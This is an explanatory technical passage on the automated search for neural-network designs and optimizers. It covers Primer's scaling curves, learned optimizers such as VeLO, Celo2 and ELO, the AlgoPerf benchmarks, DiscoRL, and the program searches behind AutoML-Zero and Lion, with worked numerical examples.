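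A factor of two over a strong baseline is still a large saving. The gains also carried over to other datasets, codebases and chips. In the largest test, with 1.9 billion weights, Primer needed a third as much computation as a Transformer modelled on a small version of GPT-3, though that baseline lacked the three improvements. In a brief test of encoder-decoder models on filling in missing text, Primer only matched the improved Transformer.

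### When scaling curves cross

For language models of a given design, loss usually falls with training computation $C$ along a curve close to

$$L = a\,C^{-k},$$

provided that developers choose the best model size for each budget. On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope $-k$. The Primer team trained models with 23 million to 385 million weights and found that the lines for Primer and the ordinary Transformers were roughly parallel. If that continued, Primer would save the same fraction of computation at any scale. If the slopes differ, however, a design that wins in small runs can lose in large ones.

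Suppose that a human design follows $L=4.00\,C^{-0.050}$ and the winner of a search follows $L=3.90\,C^{-0.045}$, with computation measured in multiples of one search run.

| Computation | Loss of human design | Loss of search winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.90 |
| 100 | 3.18 | 3.17 |
| 10,000 | 2.52 | 2.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 2.09 |

At the computation budget used in the search, the human design would need 1.7 times as much computation to match the new one. The two designs perform equally at about 160 times that budget, and at a million times, the new design needs 2.6 times as much computation to match the human one. The slopes of their loss curves are hard to tell apart in small runs because a tenfold increase in computation changes the ratio of the two losses by only about 1.2%.

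By Patterson and colleagues' figures, training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 1.6 million times as many operations as training the average candidate in the Evolved Transformer search. Like searched architectures, learned optimizers have had trouble with models much larger than those used to develop them.

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in newer changes to the Transformer. They trained models with 1.2 billion weights on 23 billion tokens, using the same settings throughout, and averaged each model's accuracy over 12 tests. Only two of the 19 changes gave a statistically significant improvement after a correction for testing so many at once. With one of these two, training broke down in all three attempts at 3 billion weights.

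Seven of the more promising changes did train successfully at the larger size, and all seven still beat the baseline, but their order changed. Softpick, a form of attention that ignores weak matches completely, fell from first place to sixth, while a combination of two common adjustments rose from seventh to first. Squared ReLU, Primer's main contribution, beat the baseline by 0.5 percentage points at 1.2 billion weights and by 0.9 points at 3 billion. The larger models had only one run each, so the exact order means little. The result suggests that researchers can use small runs to identify changes likely to help, but not to reliably pick the best one.

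The choice of measure can also mislead a search. One form of attention had a loss only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its accuracy on the 12 tests was 16 points lower. A search that scored candidates by loss would have missed most of this drop in accuracy.

Researchers are still searching for new architectures. *Composer* is a framework that searches for hybrid models, which combine different kinds of layers, and language-model agents now search for hybrid designs too. *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (2026) returns to Primer's approach of building language models from basic operations.

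### Gains that depend on scale

Small runs can also understate the value of a good idea. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the move from LSTMs to Transformers reduced the computation needed by a much larger factor in large runs than in small ones. They found the same pattern for a change in how developers divide computation between model size and training data. By their estimate, better algorithms have improved efficiency by a factor in the tens of thousands for developers with the most computation, while small developers' gains from algorithms have been closer to the gains from better hardware.

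People made both of these advances without automated search. A search confined to small runs could have missed much of the Transformer's advantage, because the advantage was small at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about research in general, that limits on computation make it harder both to discover improvements and to benefit from them.

Earlier evidence had suggested otherwise. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted several statistical models to data on existing systems and found that changes in the slopes of scaling curves had contributed almost nothing to progress. That method tests for a gradual trend across many systems, so it could miss a large change in slope caused by one or two inventions.

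*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the newer finding and uses a simple formula to explain what it could mean for automated research. The usual assumption is that capability $C$ equals the quality of the algorithms $A$ times the training computation $T$. An extreme alternative is

$$C=\min(A,T)\cdot T.$$

With $T=5$, doubling $A$ from 10 to 20 leaves capability at 25, because there is too little computation to use the better algorithms. With $T=20$, the same improvement doubles capability from 200 to 400. If progress works like this, a sudden leap in algorithms would have a limited effect until developers had enough computation to use it.

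The same paper offers another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they kept increasing their computation and looked for ideas that suited it. If so, researchers with a fixed amount of computation might find more improvements that work at small scale than the historical record suggests.

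## Learned optimizers from the first experiments to VeLO

Adam computes weight changes from gradients using a formula that people wrote. A learned optimizer replaces that formula with a small neural network that its designers train to train other networks. Almost every neural network needs an optimizer, so a better one could speed up a lot of work. Researchers had tried learned update rules since about 1990. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) revived the idea in the same year as the first controller search.

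### A network that outputs weight changes

Let $w_t$ be the weights of the network being trained at step $t$, and $g_t$ the gradient. A learned optimizer computes

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-U(g_t,s_t;\phi),$$

where $U$ is the optimizer's neural network, $\phi$ stands for that network's own weights, and $s_t$ is a memory of earlier steps, such as running averages of the gradient. Ordinary gradient descent is the special case $U=\eta g_t$.

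Andrychowicz and colleagues used an LSTM with two layers of 20 units. They applied it to each weight separately, with the same $\phi$ for all weights but a separate memory for each. This kept the optimizer small and let it train networks of any size. Most later designs use a plain feed-forward network and supply the running averages as inputs. The usual version, described in *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026), takes 39 inputs for each weight, has two hidden layers of four units, and contains 197 weights of its own.

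A toy version with two inputs shows one step. Suppose a weight of 0.500 has a gradient of 0.20, the running average of its gradients was 0.10, and the average of their squares is steady at 0.04. If the new gradient counts for 10% of the running average, that average becomes 0.11. Dividing by the square root of 0.04 gives the inputs $x_1=1.0$ for the gradient and $x_2=0.55$ for its average. The optimizer then computes

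$$h_1=\max(0,\;0.5x_1+x_2)=1.05,\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2)=0.45,$$

$$d=0.8h_1-0.4h_2=0.66.$$

With a step size of 0.001, the weight moves from 0.50000 to 0.49934. A slightly simplified Adam would use only $x_2$ and move the weight by 0.00055. If the next gradient is −0.20, the inputs become −1.0 and 0.395, both hidden units output zero, and the weight doesn't change, whereas Adam would move it about 0.0004 further in the original direction. Other values of the optimizer's weights would produce different updates, and some would reproduce Adam exactly.

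Meta-training is the search for good values of these weights. The usual objective is the average loss over a whole training run,

$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(w_t)\right],$$

where $\ell(w_t)$ is the loss after $t$ steps and the expectation covers many training tasks and random starting weights. Some designers use only the final loss, $\ell(w_T)$, which rewards the end result and ignores how the run got there.

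In the 2016 experiments, the team trained one optimizer in 100-step runs on a network with a single layer of 20 units that classified handwritten digits. It beat Adam and three other standard methods, each with a tuned learning rate, and stayed ahead when run for 200 steps. It also worked on a network with 40 units and on one with two layers, but failed when the team replaced the network's S-shaped activation function with a ReLU. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the team needed two LSTMs, one for the convolutional layers and one for the rest, whereas Adam handles all these cases with one formula.

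### Why meta-training is hard

The obvious way to meta-train an optimizer is to backpropagate through a whole training run to get the gradient with respect to $\phi$. The effect of an early update on the final loss is then a product of factors, one for each later step. If each factor enlarges a small change by 5%, the change grows 2.7-fold in 20 steps, 132-fold in 100 steps and by a factor of about $10^{21}$ in 1,000 steps. The gradient becomes useless long before the run reaches a realistic length.

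Andrychowicz and colleagues avoided this by working backwards through only 20 steps at a time. But short stretches favour the wrong optimizers. Suppose one rule cuts the loss from 5 to 3 in 20 steps and then stalls at 2.5, while a slower rule reaches only 4 after 20 steps but gets down to 1 after 10,000. Meta-training on 20-step runs would choose the first. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* that short stretches give strongly biased gradients, while long ones give exploding gradients.

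Evolution strategies offer a way round, because they need no backward calculation. The program adds random noise $\epsilon_i$ to the optimizer's weights, trains a network with the altered optimizer, does the same with the noise subtracted, and compares the two results:

$$\nabla_\phi L\approx\frac{1}{2\sigma^2 n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i\,\big[L(\phi+\epsilon_i)-L(\phi-\epsilon_i)\big].$$

Here $L$ is the meta-training objective, $\sigma$ is the typical size of the noise and $n$ is the number of pairs. If the toy optimizer's weight is 0.8 and $\sigma=0.1$, the program might try 0.9 and 0.7. If those training runs end with losses of 1.95 and 2.05 respectively, the estimated gradient is $0.1\times(-0.10)/0.02=-0.5$, so the program raises the weight. The method effectively averages over nearby optimizers, which smooths out the extreme sensitivity that makes the exact gradient explode.

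This method requires a lot of computation, because each pair takes two complete training runs and a single pair gives a very noisy estimate. In 2021, Paul Vicol and co-workers introduced persistent evolution strategies, which split a run into segments of perhaps 50 steps and update the optimizer after each one. The program keeps a running total of the noise from earlier segments, so the estimate still accounts for the delayed effects of early updates and stays unbiased.

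### VeLO

Google researchers tried to overcome the remaining problems by scaling up meta-training. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) built *VeLO*, short for versatile learned optimizer, which was meant to train almost any network without tuning. Its meta-training used about a hundred times as much computation and a thousand times as many tasks as their previous effort.

VeLO has two levels so that it can use a sophisticated update rule without too much computation. A calculation for every weight has to be tiny, but a model with 100 million weights may store them in only a couple of hundred arrays, or tensors, so a calculation for every tensor can be much larger. VeLO runs an LSTM with 512 units for each tensor. The LSTM receives summaries of the tensor's weights and gradients, the current loss and the fraction of training completed. It outputs the weights of a very small network, with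 two layers of four units, which computes the change for each weight in the tensor. The LSTMs also share a signal, so what happens in one layer can affect the updates in another.

For meta-training, a program generated tasks by randomly choosing a type of network, a dataset, a loss function and settings such as depth and width. The types included convolutional networks, Transformers and other learned optimizers. The program also altered many tasks, for example by rescaling weights or reducing numerical precision, and picked quick tasks more often than slow ones. Losses on different tasks have very different scales, so the team scaled each task's gradient to the same length before averaging.

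Meta-training sought to minimize the training loss at the end of the run, using evolution strategies over complete runs. It took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. Moudgil and colleagues estimate that this was about ten times the computation used for GPT-3.

Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 tasks small enough for one chip to finish within an hour. They measured how many steps Adam, with the best of 15 learning rates, would need to match the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000 steps. VeLO was faster on every task, more than four times as fast on about half, and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. A single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 configurations of NAdamW, a more flexible relative of Adam, on more than 85% of the tasks.

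As in the Primer comparison, these ratios make the advantage look larger than the gap in loss does, because loss curves flatten. If Adam's loss is 1.00 after 10,000 steps and falls by 0.01 each time the run doubles in length, an optimizer that reaches 0.98 in 10,000 steps counts as four times as fast. The ratios also measure steps, not time, and the test tasks resembled the ones used in meta-training. The NAdamW comparison is stronger evidence, because few users could run 1,000 trials.

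VeLO also learned some techniques that people use, such as increasing step sizes at the start of training and reducing them towards the end, though nobody had programmed a schedule. For small Transformers, it could use batches about ten times as large as Adam could before results got worse, which helps when many chips share the work. That advantage disappeared in a Transformer with 100 million weights.

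The paper is candid about where VeLO fails:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Image Transformer, 650 million weights | Worse than a heavily tuned Adam |
| Language model, 8 billion weights | Unstable, and worse than an untuned standard optimizer with a quarter of the batch size |
| Network for predicting properties of materials | Much better than tuned Adam up to about 150,000 steps, but worse from 200,000 |
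| Continuing a finished run | The loss often jumps or slowly diverges |
| Teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk | Less successful than Adam; with one training method, the robot only stood still |

Problems generally began when models had more than about 500 million weights. Few of the meta-training tasks used models even 5% of that size, and none ran for more than 200,000 steps, so both failures occurred outside the range of VeLO's meta-training. By 2022, 500 million weights was already small for a language model, and VeLO could not handle the runs where a faster optimizer would save the most money.

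### AlgoPerf and the re-test

Comparing optimizers fairly is difficult because the results depend so much on tuning. The industry consortium MLCommons addresses this with a benchmark called AlgoPerf. Each task, or workload, fixes the network, the dataset, the hardware and a target, such as a given validation accuracy. Entrants may change only the training algorithm, and their score depends on how long it takes to reach the target.

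To combine results across workloads, the organizers divide each entry's time on a workload by the fastest entry's time. They then plot the share of workloads on which the entry is within a factor $\tau$ of the fastest. The score is the area under this curve, scaled so that an entry that is fastest on every workload scores 1. If $\tau$ runs from 1 to 4, an entry that is fastest on one of two workloads and takes twice as long as the winner on the other scores $(0.5\times1+1\times2)/3=0.83$. If it never reaches the target on the second workload, it scores 0.5, so missing a target lowers the score much more than taking twice as long to reach it.

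*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to VeLO on four of the workloads: classifying ImageNet images, predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing medical scans and predicting the properties of molecules. The paper compared VeLO with five standard optimizers at default settings, which included a learning rate that rose briefly and then declined.

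They first found that VeLO does have a setting that needs tuning. The user must enter the number of training steps in advance, and VeLO's schedule depends on that number. When the team entered the number of steps that would fit in the time limit, VeLO reached the training target for molecules in 13,215 seconds but missed the target for advertisements. When they entered three quarters of that number, it reached the advertising target in 6,088 seconds but missed the molecule target.

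The second finding was that VeLO did not consistently reach lower losses in a fixed number of steps. It had the lowest training loss on molecules, 0.0153 against Adam's 0.0165, but on ImageNet its training loss was 0.105 against 0.047. On validation data, however, VeLO was the best of the six optimizers on ImageNet and the worst on molecules.

The third finding concerned speed, for which the team calculated AlgoPerf scores:

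| Optimizer | Training target, by time | Training target, by steps | Validation target, by time | Validation target, by steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| VeLO, told to expect 75% of the steps | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Rezk and colleagues concluded that VeLO does not train faster. Their results on training loss, which VeLO was trained to reduce, clearly support this, since Adam was the fastest on all four workloads. But on validation data, which matters more to most users, VeLO scored highest by time. The team suggested that several of the networks were overfitting, so an optimizer that reduced training loss less effectively could do better on new data. They also pointed out that VeLO's slower steps acted like early stopping. The slower steps can't fully explain VeLO's lead,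 because the version configured for fewer steps also led when they counted steps instead of time.

Four workloads are too few to settle which optimizer is best, but the large speed-ups on the 83 small tasks did not carry over to these bigger, standard ones, even against untuned competitors. This matters because the 4,000 TPU-months used to train VeLO can be worthwhile only if many people use it on tasks it was not trained on.

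### Hand-designed winners

AlgoPerf also held an open competition, which drew 18 entries from ten teams. In one track, entrants supplied a range of hyperparameters and the organizers tried five settings on each workload. In the self-tuning track, an entry had to work on every workload without outside tuning, as VeLO was supposed to. The organizers repeated everything five times and used the median. They also tested slightly altered workloads to catch entries that suited only the published ones. Scoring took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight GPUs each.

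Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) report in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* that people had designed both winners. Distributed Shampoo won the first track, training about 28% faster on average than a well-tuned NAdamW. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, while Shampoo also tracks how the gradients in a layer vary together and rescales combinations of weights. Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning track by averaging the weights during training, which removes the need for a learning-rate schedule. It was about 8% faster than the organizers' baseline, which no other self-tuning entry beat.

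These gains are modest compared with VeLO's headline figures, but they were measured in wall-clock time on realistic workloads and against stronger baselines. No entry reached every target, which left room for a better optimizer of either kind.

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer round of the self-tuning track with nine workloads, including a language model. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW again came first out of 13 entries, although it reached only six of the nine targets. The second-place entry was effectively a very well-tuned AdamW, the common version of Adam with a separate penalty on large weights. None of the 13 entries was a neural network, and the only machine-discovered rule among them was Lion, which came from a search over short programs.

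### Meta-training on a small budget

After VeLO, researchers mostly looked for learned optimizers that needed less compute and worked on larger models. In 2024, Benjamin Thérien and co-workers introduced μLO, which uses a set of scaling rules called the maximal update parametrization, or μP. The rules adjust the starting weights and the size of each layer's updates according to the layer's width, so that an update changes the layer's output by about the same amount in narrow and wide networks. For an optimizer trained only on narrow networks, conditions in a wide network are then closer to those in its training.

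Software was another obstacle because VeLO ran only in Google's JAX framework, and most researchers use PyTorch. PyLO, a library released in 2025, made learned optimizers available in PyTorch and included faster code for running them on GPUs.

In 2025, Abhinav Moudgil and colleagues reduced meta-training to 24 GPU-hours with Celo, but it did not generalize to large tasks, which they attribute to its learned schedule. Their next version, Celo2, learns only the shape of the update and leaves the step size and schedule to the user. It divides each update by its typical size, so the network cannot take steps that are far too large on an unfamiliar model. Meta-training Celo2 took 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks, all classifying images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels.

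Variety in the tasks mattered more than the size of the optimizer. To vary the tasks during meta-training, the program multiplied each network's starting weights by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000. Without this rescaling, a language model with 30 million weights ended with a validation loss of 4.42 instead of 3.81. In the optimizer itself, hidden layers of eight units worked better than layers of four and slightly better than layers of 16 or 32.

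Celo2 trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights and did better than both tuned AdamW and VeLO, even though its practice networks were about a millionth the size and worked only on tiny pictures. It is unclear how much the learned part contributed, because Celo2 also uses hand-designed methods. It borrows a step from Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and co-workers designed in 2024. Muon takes the running average of the gradients for a weight matrix and evens it out, so that rare directions get updates about as large as common ones. Celo2 does the same to its network's output, and it uses Adam for some weights, such as those for word fragments.

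With matching step scales, the two optimizers differ only in that Celo2 uses a learned network where Muon uses the running average. On a model with 124 million weights, Celo2 reached a loss of 3.3559 and Muon 3.3564. Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but the learned network made almost no difference to the final loss. Celo2 also needs about five times as much memory as the model's weights alone, compared with three times for Adam, and the step it borrows from Muon makes training take about 1.3 times as long.

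Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026) reduced meta-training still further, to 0.87 GPU-hours, in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*. Their optimizer stores average gradients from several separate periods of the run, from the latest step to the distant past. A network then decides how much each period should count, using one set of proportions for up to 256 weights at a time. They compared it with earlier learned optimizers on 12 small tasks:

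| Optimizer | Average gain over Adam at default settings | Tuned for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | +5.3% | no |
| VeLO | +4.5% | no |
| SGD with momentum | +3.7% | yes |
| Adam | +2.9% | yes |
| μLO | +0.4% | no |
| Celo2 | −6.0% | no |

SGD with momentum is gradient descent with a running average of the gradients. VeLO performed well here, as it had on small tasks, and remained the best learned optimizer on an image Transformer and a small language model. The test comes from a rival team and may be unfair to Celo2, whose designers expect users to tune the step size. On one larger language model, with 110 million weights, the new optimizer exactly matched Adam, with both ending at a loss of 7.41. The tie is weak evidence because neither optimizer trained the model well; a much smaller model of the same type reached a loss of 3.4 to 3.7.

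### Practising the later part of a run

Learned optimizers struggle with long runs partly because of how they are meta-trained. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, observe that every practice run in meta-training starts from random weights. The optimizer therefore keeps practising the first steps long after it has mastered them, and rarely reaches the later steps where small errors have built up. The team, which includes James Harrison, one of VeLO's main designers, also writes that learned optimizers often do worse than comparable hand-designed ones.

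Their method, ELO, saves the state of a practice run at its lowest loss, just before it stalls or goes wrong. Most new practice runs then start from a saved state instead of from the beginning. This made meta-training unstable at first, so the team added a hand-designed optimizer as a teacher. Meta-training initially rewards the learned optimizer for imitating the teacher's updates, then gradually shifts to rewarding it for reducing the loss, which lets it surpass the teacher.

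The improvement was largest for a simple learned optimizer without Muon's procedure. On ImageNet, an image Transformer reached 32.1% accuracy with the original version of this optimizer and 75.2% with the ELO version, compared with 74.0% with AdamW. Celo2 with ELO reached 76.4%. All the ELO versions needed less than seven GPU-hours of meta-training. For image tasks, the team distorted the training images more heavily with the learned optimizers than with AdamW, because each optimizer worked best at the level used for it.

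Scaling to larger models remained a problem. Celo2 with ELO beat AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon did best at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers transfer less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones, and think larger-scale meta-training and rules such as μP could help. Searched Transformers had a similar problem, since their advantage in small runs could shrink or reverse in large ones. Hand-designed optimizers can lose their advantage too. Kasimbeg and colleagues cite a comparison on language models in which Muon did best in short runs but fell behind two other methods in longer ones.

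### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

Meta-training has had a clearer success with rules for reinforcement learning than with optimizers. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Junhyuk Oh, David Silver and co-workers at Google DeepMind described DiscoRL, a learned rule for reinforcement learning, which is the kind of training that the first architecture-search controllers used.

In most reinforcement learning systems, people decide what the program, or agent, should predict, such as its total future reward, and write formulas for correcting those predictions. DiscoRL leaves much of this to a second neural network, which receives the agent's recent actions, rewards and predictions and outputs targets for the agent's actions and predictions. Some of the predictions have no meaning fixed in advance, so meta-training can shape them into whatever is useful. Gradient descent still adjusts the agent's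 weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets. Unlike VeLO, which replaces the rule that changes the weights, DiscoRL replaces the formulas that define what the agent learns.

The team meta-trained the rule with many agents playing 57 Atari games. On those games, it beat the leading hand-designed rules, including the one in MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system. It also beat existing rules on ProcGen, a collection of games not used in meta-training. A version meta-trained on 103 games and other environments generalized even better.

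## Optimizers found by program search: Lion and its predecessors

A neural-network optimizer such as VeLO is hard to inspect because many weights jointly determine each update. Some researchers instead searched for an update rule of a few lines, like Adam's. People can read such a rule, simplify it and copy it into any training code, and it adds almost no computation to each training step. The best-known result is Lion, which Google researchers published in 2023 after two earlier attempts at the company.

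### A controller that writes formulas

Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, reused the trained controller from architecture search. Instead of layers, the controller wrote formulas in groups of five choices: two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, a function for each, and an operation $b$ to combine them. With learning rate $\lambda$, the weight change was

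$$\Delta w=\lambda\; b\big(u_1(x_1),\,u_2(x_2)\big).$$

The inputs included the gradient $g$, its running average $m$ and the complete Adam update. A formula could have up to four groups, and the result of one group could serve as an input to the next. To score a formula, a program tried it with seven learning rates for one epoch each, then used the best rate to train a two-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for five epochs. This usually took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and a search with 100 processors typically finished within a day.

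Many of the good formulas compared the sign of the gradient with the sign of its running average. Two of them became named optimizers:

$$\text{PowerSign: } \lambda\,e^{\,\text{sign}(g)\,\text{sign}(m)}\,g,\qquad \text{AddSign: } \lambda\,\big(1+\text{sign}(g)\,\text{sign}(m)\big)\,g.$$

Suppose the gradient is 0.20. If the running average is also positive, PowerSign multiplies the gradient by 2.72 to get 0.54, and AddSign doubles it to 0.40. If the average is negative, the gradient has recently changed direction, so PowerSign shrinks it to 0.07 and AddSign skips the step.

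A version of PowerSign raised the ImageNet accuracy of a small NASNet-A from 73.5% to 73.9%, and PowerSign scored half a BLEU point higher than Adam in Google's translation system. On the Penn Treebank, however, PowerSign did worse than Adam, with a perplexity of 64.8 compared with 63.3. On CIFAR-10 with a standard learning-rate schedule, the new rules only matched plain gradient descent. Lion's designers later tuned both rules for two image Transformers, and both did worse than all five hand-designed optimizers in the comparison. On the larger Transformer, the two rules scored 78.95% and 78.50%, while the hand-designed optimizers scored between 79.85% and 80.32%.

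### Whole learning algorithms from school mathematics

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove most of the human design from the search. Each candidate was a complete learning algorithm, with one function to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from each example. The search built these functions from 65 operations that people typically learn by high school, with no derivatives and nothing specific to machine learning. It used evolution with ageing, the method behind AmoebaNet, and started from empty programs. Each processor core tested 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second on tiny tasks.

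Working programs are very rare in such a space. Even for linear regression, with only the necessary operations allowed and the program's length fixed, about one random program in ten million did as well as the standard method. Evolutionary search succeeded five times as often, and its advantage grew on harder problems. In the DARTS space, by contrast, nearly every random design was good, and search added little.

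In one experiment, Real and colleagues generated data from small neural networks with random weights and restricted the search to the operations that a two-layer network needs. When a program had to match only one network, evolutionary search produced a program with that network's weights written into it. The search produced backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients through several layers, when a program had to match 100 different networks.

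They then allowed the full list and searched for programs that could tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart. The best program reached 84.06% accuracy, compared with 82.22% for an ordinary two-layer network whose tuning had used as much computation as the whole search. This program added noise to the images, scaled each gradient to a fixed length and combined the weights from all training steps, all known techniques. Evolution also adapted programs to the task. All 30 searches produced a learning rate that declined over time when training lasted ten epochs, but only three did when it lasted 100.

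People had to clean up the winning code and work out which numbers in it were hyperparameters before they could use it on new tasks. The programs also could not express convolutions, which good image networks relied on. AutoML-Zero showed that evolution could find real learning methods starting from very little, but only methods people already had.

### The search that produced Lion

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) narrowed the search to the optimizer in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*. Each candidate was a short program that received the weights, their gradients, the scheduled learning rate and two arrays for past information, and returned the weight changes. Each line applied one of 45 mathematical functions, and a program could have any number of lines. Unlike the 2017 search, this one could change how the running averages worked.

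The best of two million random programs was still much worse than AdamW on a test task that needed little computation. The team therefore filled the starting population of 1,000 with copies of AdamW. It again used evolution with ageing, where each change inserted a line, deleted a line or altered one of a function's inputs. This search did better than random search and better than tuning AdamW's constants, although both had four times as much computation.

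Before running a program, the software checked it for errors and looked for an earlier program that computed the same thing. By the end of a search, it could reuse an earlier score for about 89% of candidates, which cut the computation roughly tenfold. Each search still ran 20,000 to 30,000 programs, for up to 20 minutes each on one TPU chip. Five searches starting from AdamW, and another round starting from the best program they found, took about 3,000 chip-days. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) left this kind of search out of its experiments partly because the search needs so many evaluations.

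The target tasks could be more than 10,000 times larger than the small tasks used to test programs during the search. As a search went on, its programs kept improving on the small tasks but eventually began to do worse on a task about 500 times larger. This decline began early in half of 50 searches, and the searches where it began late produced optimizers that generalized better. The team selected programs in stages. Those that beat the baseline on a task 10 times larger than the original advanced to a task 100 times larger.

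Software first simplified the winning program by deleting the lines that had no effect on the output, which made up about 70% of a typical program by the end of a search. People then removed a hyperbolic cosine whose result the next step overwrote. They also removed a clipping function and an arcsine, after checking that training went equally well without them. They recognized that three other lines, which divided a number by the square root of its square, computed the number's sign.

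They also simplified the memory. The program blended the gradient $g$ with a stored array $v$, and then blended the result with the gradient again to get the new $v$. With the constants rounded, these two steps reduce to one:

$$v_{\text{new}}=-0.1\,g+1.1\,(0.1\,g+0.9\,v)=0.01\,g+0.99\,v.$$

This is a running average, so a single stored array is enough. The program's exact constants, 0.899 and 1.109, would have given $0.003\,g+0.997\,v$, so the rounding also made the influence of old gradients decay about three times as fast. Both the search and the people who edited its output therefore shaped Lion, whose name is short for "EvoLved Sign Momentum".

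### Lion's rule and AdamW's

In the table, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is now the strength of the weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. The table omits the small constant that prevents division by zero in AdamW and AdamW's correction for averages that start at zero.

| Step | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Blend the gradient with the stored average | $m\leftarrow0.9m+0.1g$ | $c=0.9m+0.1g$ |
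| Track the squared gradients | $v\leftarrow0.999v+0.001g^2$ | none |
| Set the direction and size | $u=m/\sqrt{v}$ | $u=\text{sign}(c)$ |
| Change the weight | $w\leftarrow w-\eta(u+\lambda w)$ | $w\leftarrow w-\eta(u+\lambda w)$ |
| Update the stored average | done in the first step | $m\leftarrow0.99m+0.01g$ |

Apart from weight decay, Lion moves every weight by the same distance, and only the direction varies. Earlier optimizers such as signSGD also used the signs of gradients. Lion's innovation was to blend in the latest gradient at 10% for the update but only 1% for the stored average, so it keeps about ten times as long a gradient history as AdamW and still responds quickly to new gradients. When Chen and colleagues used one average for both, a small image Transformer scored 78.2%, compared with 79.5% with Lion and 78.9% with AdamW. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes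 another evolutionary search that produced a sign-based update, but one that also kept Adam-style scaling.

To compare one step, take a weight of 0.5 with a stored average of $m=0.03$ under both optimizers, and let $v=0.04$. AdamW has a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01. Lion has a tenth of the learning rate and ten times the weight decay, a typical adjustment. The new gradient is −0.20, against the recent trend. Both optimizers compute the blend

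$$0.9\times0.03+0.1\times(-0.20)=0.007.$$

AdamW divides 0.007 by $\sqrt{0.04}$ to get 0.035 and adds 0.005 for weight decay. It lowers the weight by $0.001\times0.040=0.00004$, to 0.49996. Lion replaces 0.007 with its sign, +1, and adds 0.05 for weight decay. It lowers the weight by $0.0001\times1.05=0.000105$, to 0.499895, and stores a new average of 0.0277.

If the gradient had been −0.30, the blend would have been −0.003. AdamW would have moved the weight to 0.50001, almost the same as before, but Lion would have taken nearly a full step the other way, to 0.500095. Modest noise in the gradient can therefore reverse Lion's step when the blend is close to zero.

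### Reported gains, and when to expect them

Chen and colleagues tested Lion on many kinds of model, and tuned the learning rate and weight decay for every optimizer:

| Task | Baseline | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Image Transformer on ImageNet, plain training | 75.48% (AdamW) | 77.44% |
| Same model, heavily distorted training images | 80.12% (AdamW) | 80.77% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 76.34% (AdamW) | 76.45% |
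| Model trained on captioned images, tested on ImageNet without further training | 85.7% (Adafactor) | 88.3% |
| Image generation, FID score (lower is better) | 4.7 (AdamW) | 4.1 |
| Language model with 7.5 billion weights, average of 21 tests | 61.3 (Adafactor) | 61.7 |

Adafactor is a relative of Adam that uses less memory. The 88.3% result was two percentage points above the previous record. For image Transformers first trained on a large internal Google dataset, Lion cut computation by a factor of up to five. The image generator, a diffusion model that turns noise into a picture in many small steps, reached AdamW's final quality in 2.3 times fewer training steps with Lion.

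Lion's results for language were weaker. Lion trained a 731-million-weight model on a collection of books about twice as fast as AdamW. But when the team trained models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens each, those trained with Lion and Adafactor had the same perplexity throughout training. Lion had the higher average score on the language tests, but Chen and colleagues considered perplexity arguably the more reliable measure.

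Lion's update rule guarantees a memory saving, because it stores one extra number for every weight where AdamW stores two. At 32-bit precision, storing one extra number per weight takes about 4 gigabytes per billion weights (Ranganath, 2026, *Navigating LLM Valley*). Chen and colleagues could train one image Transformer on 8 TPU chips with Lion, but needed 16 with AdamW. Lion's steps were also usually 2% to 15% faster. Google adopted Lion for the model that predicts clicks on its search ads.

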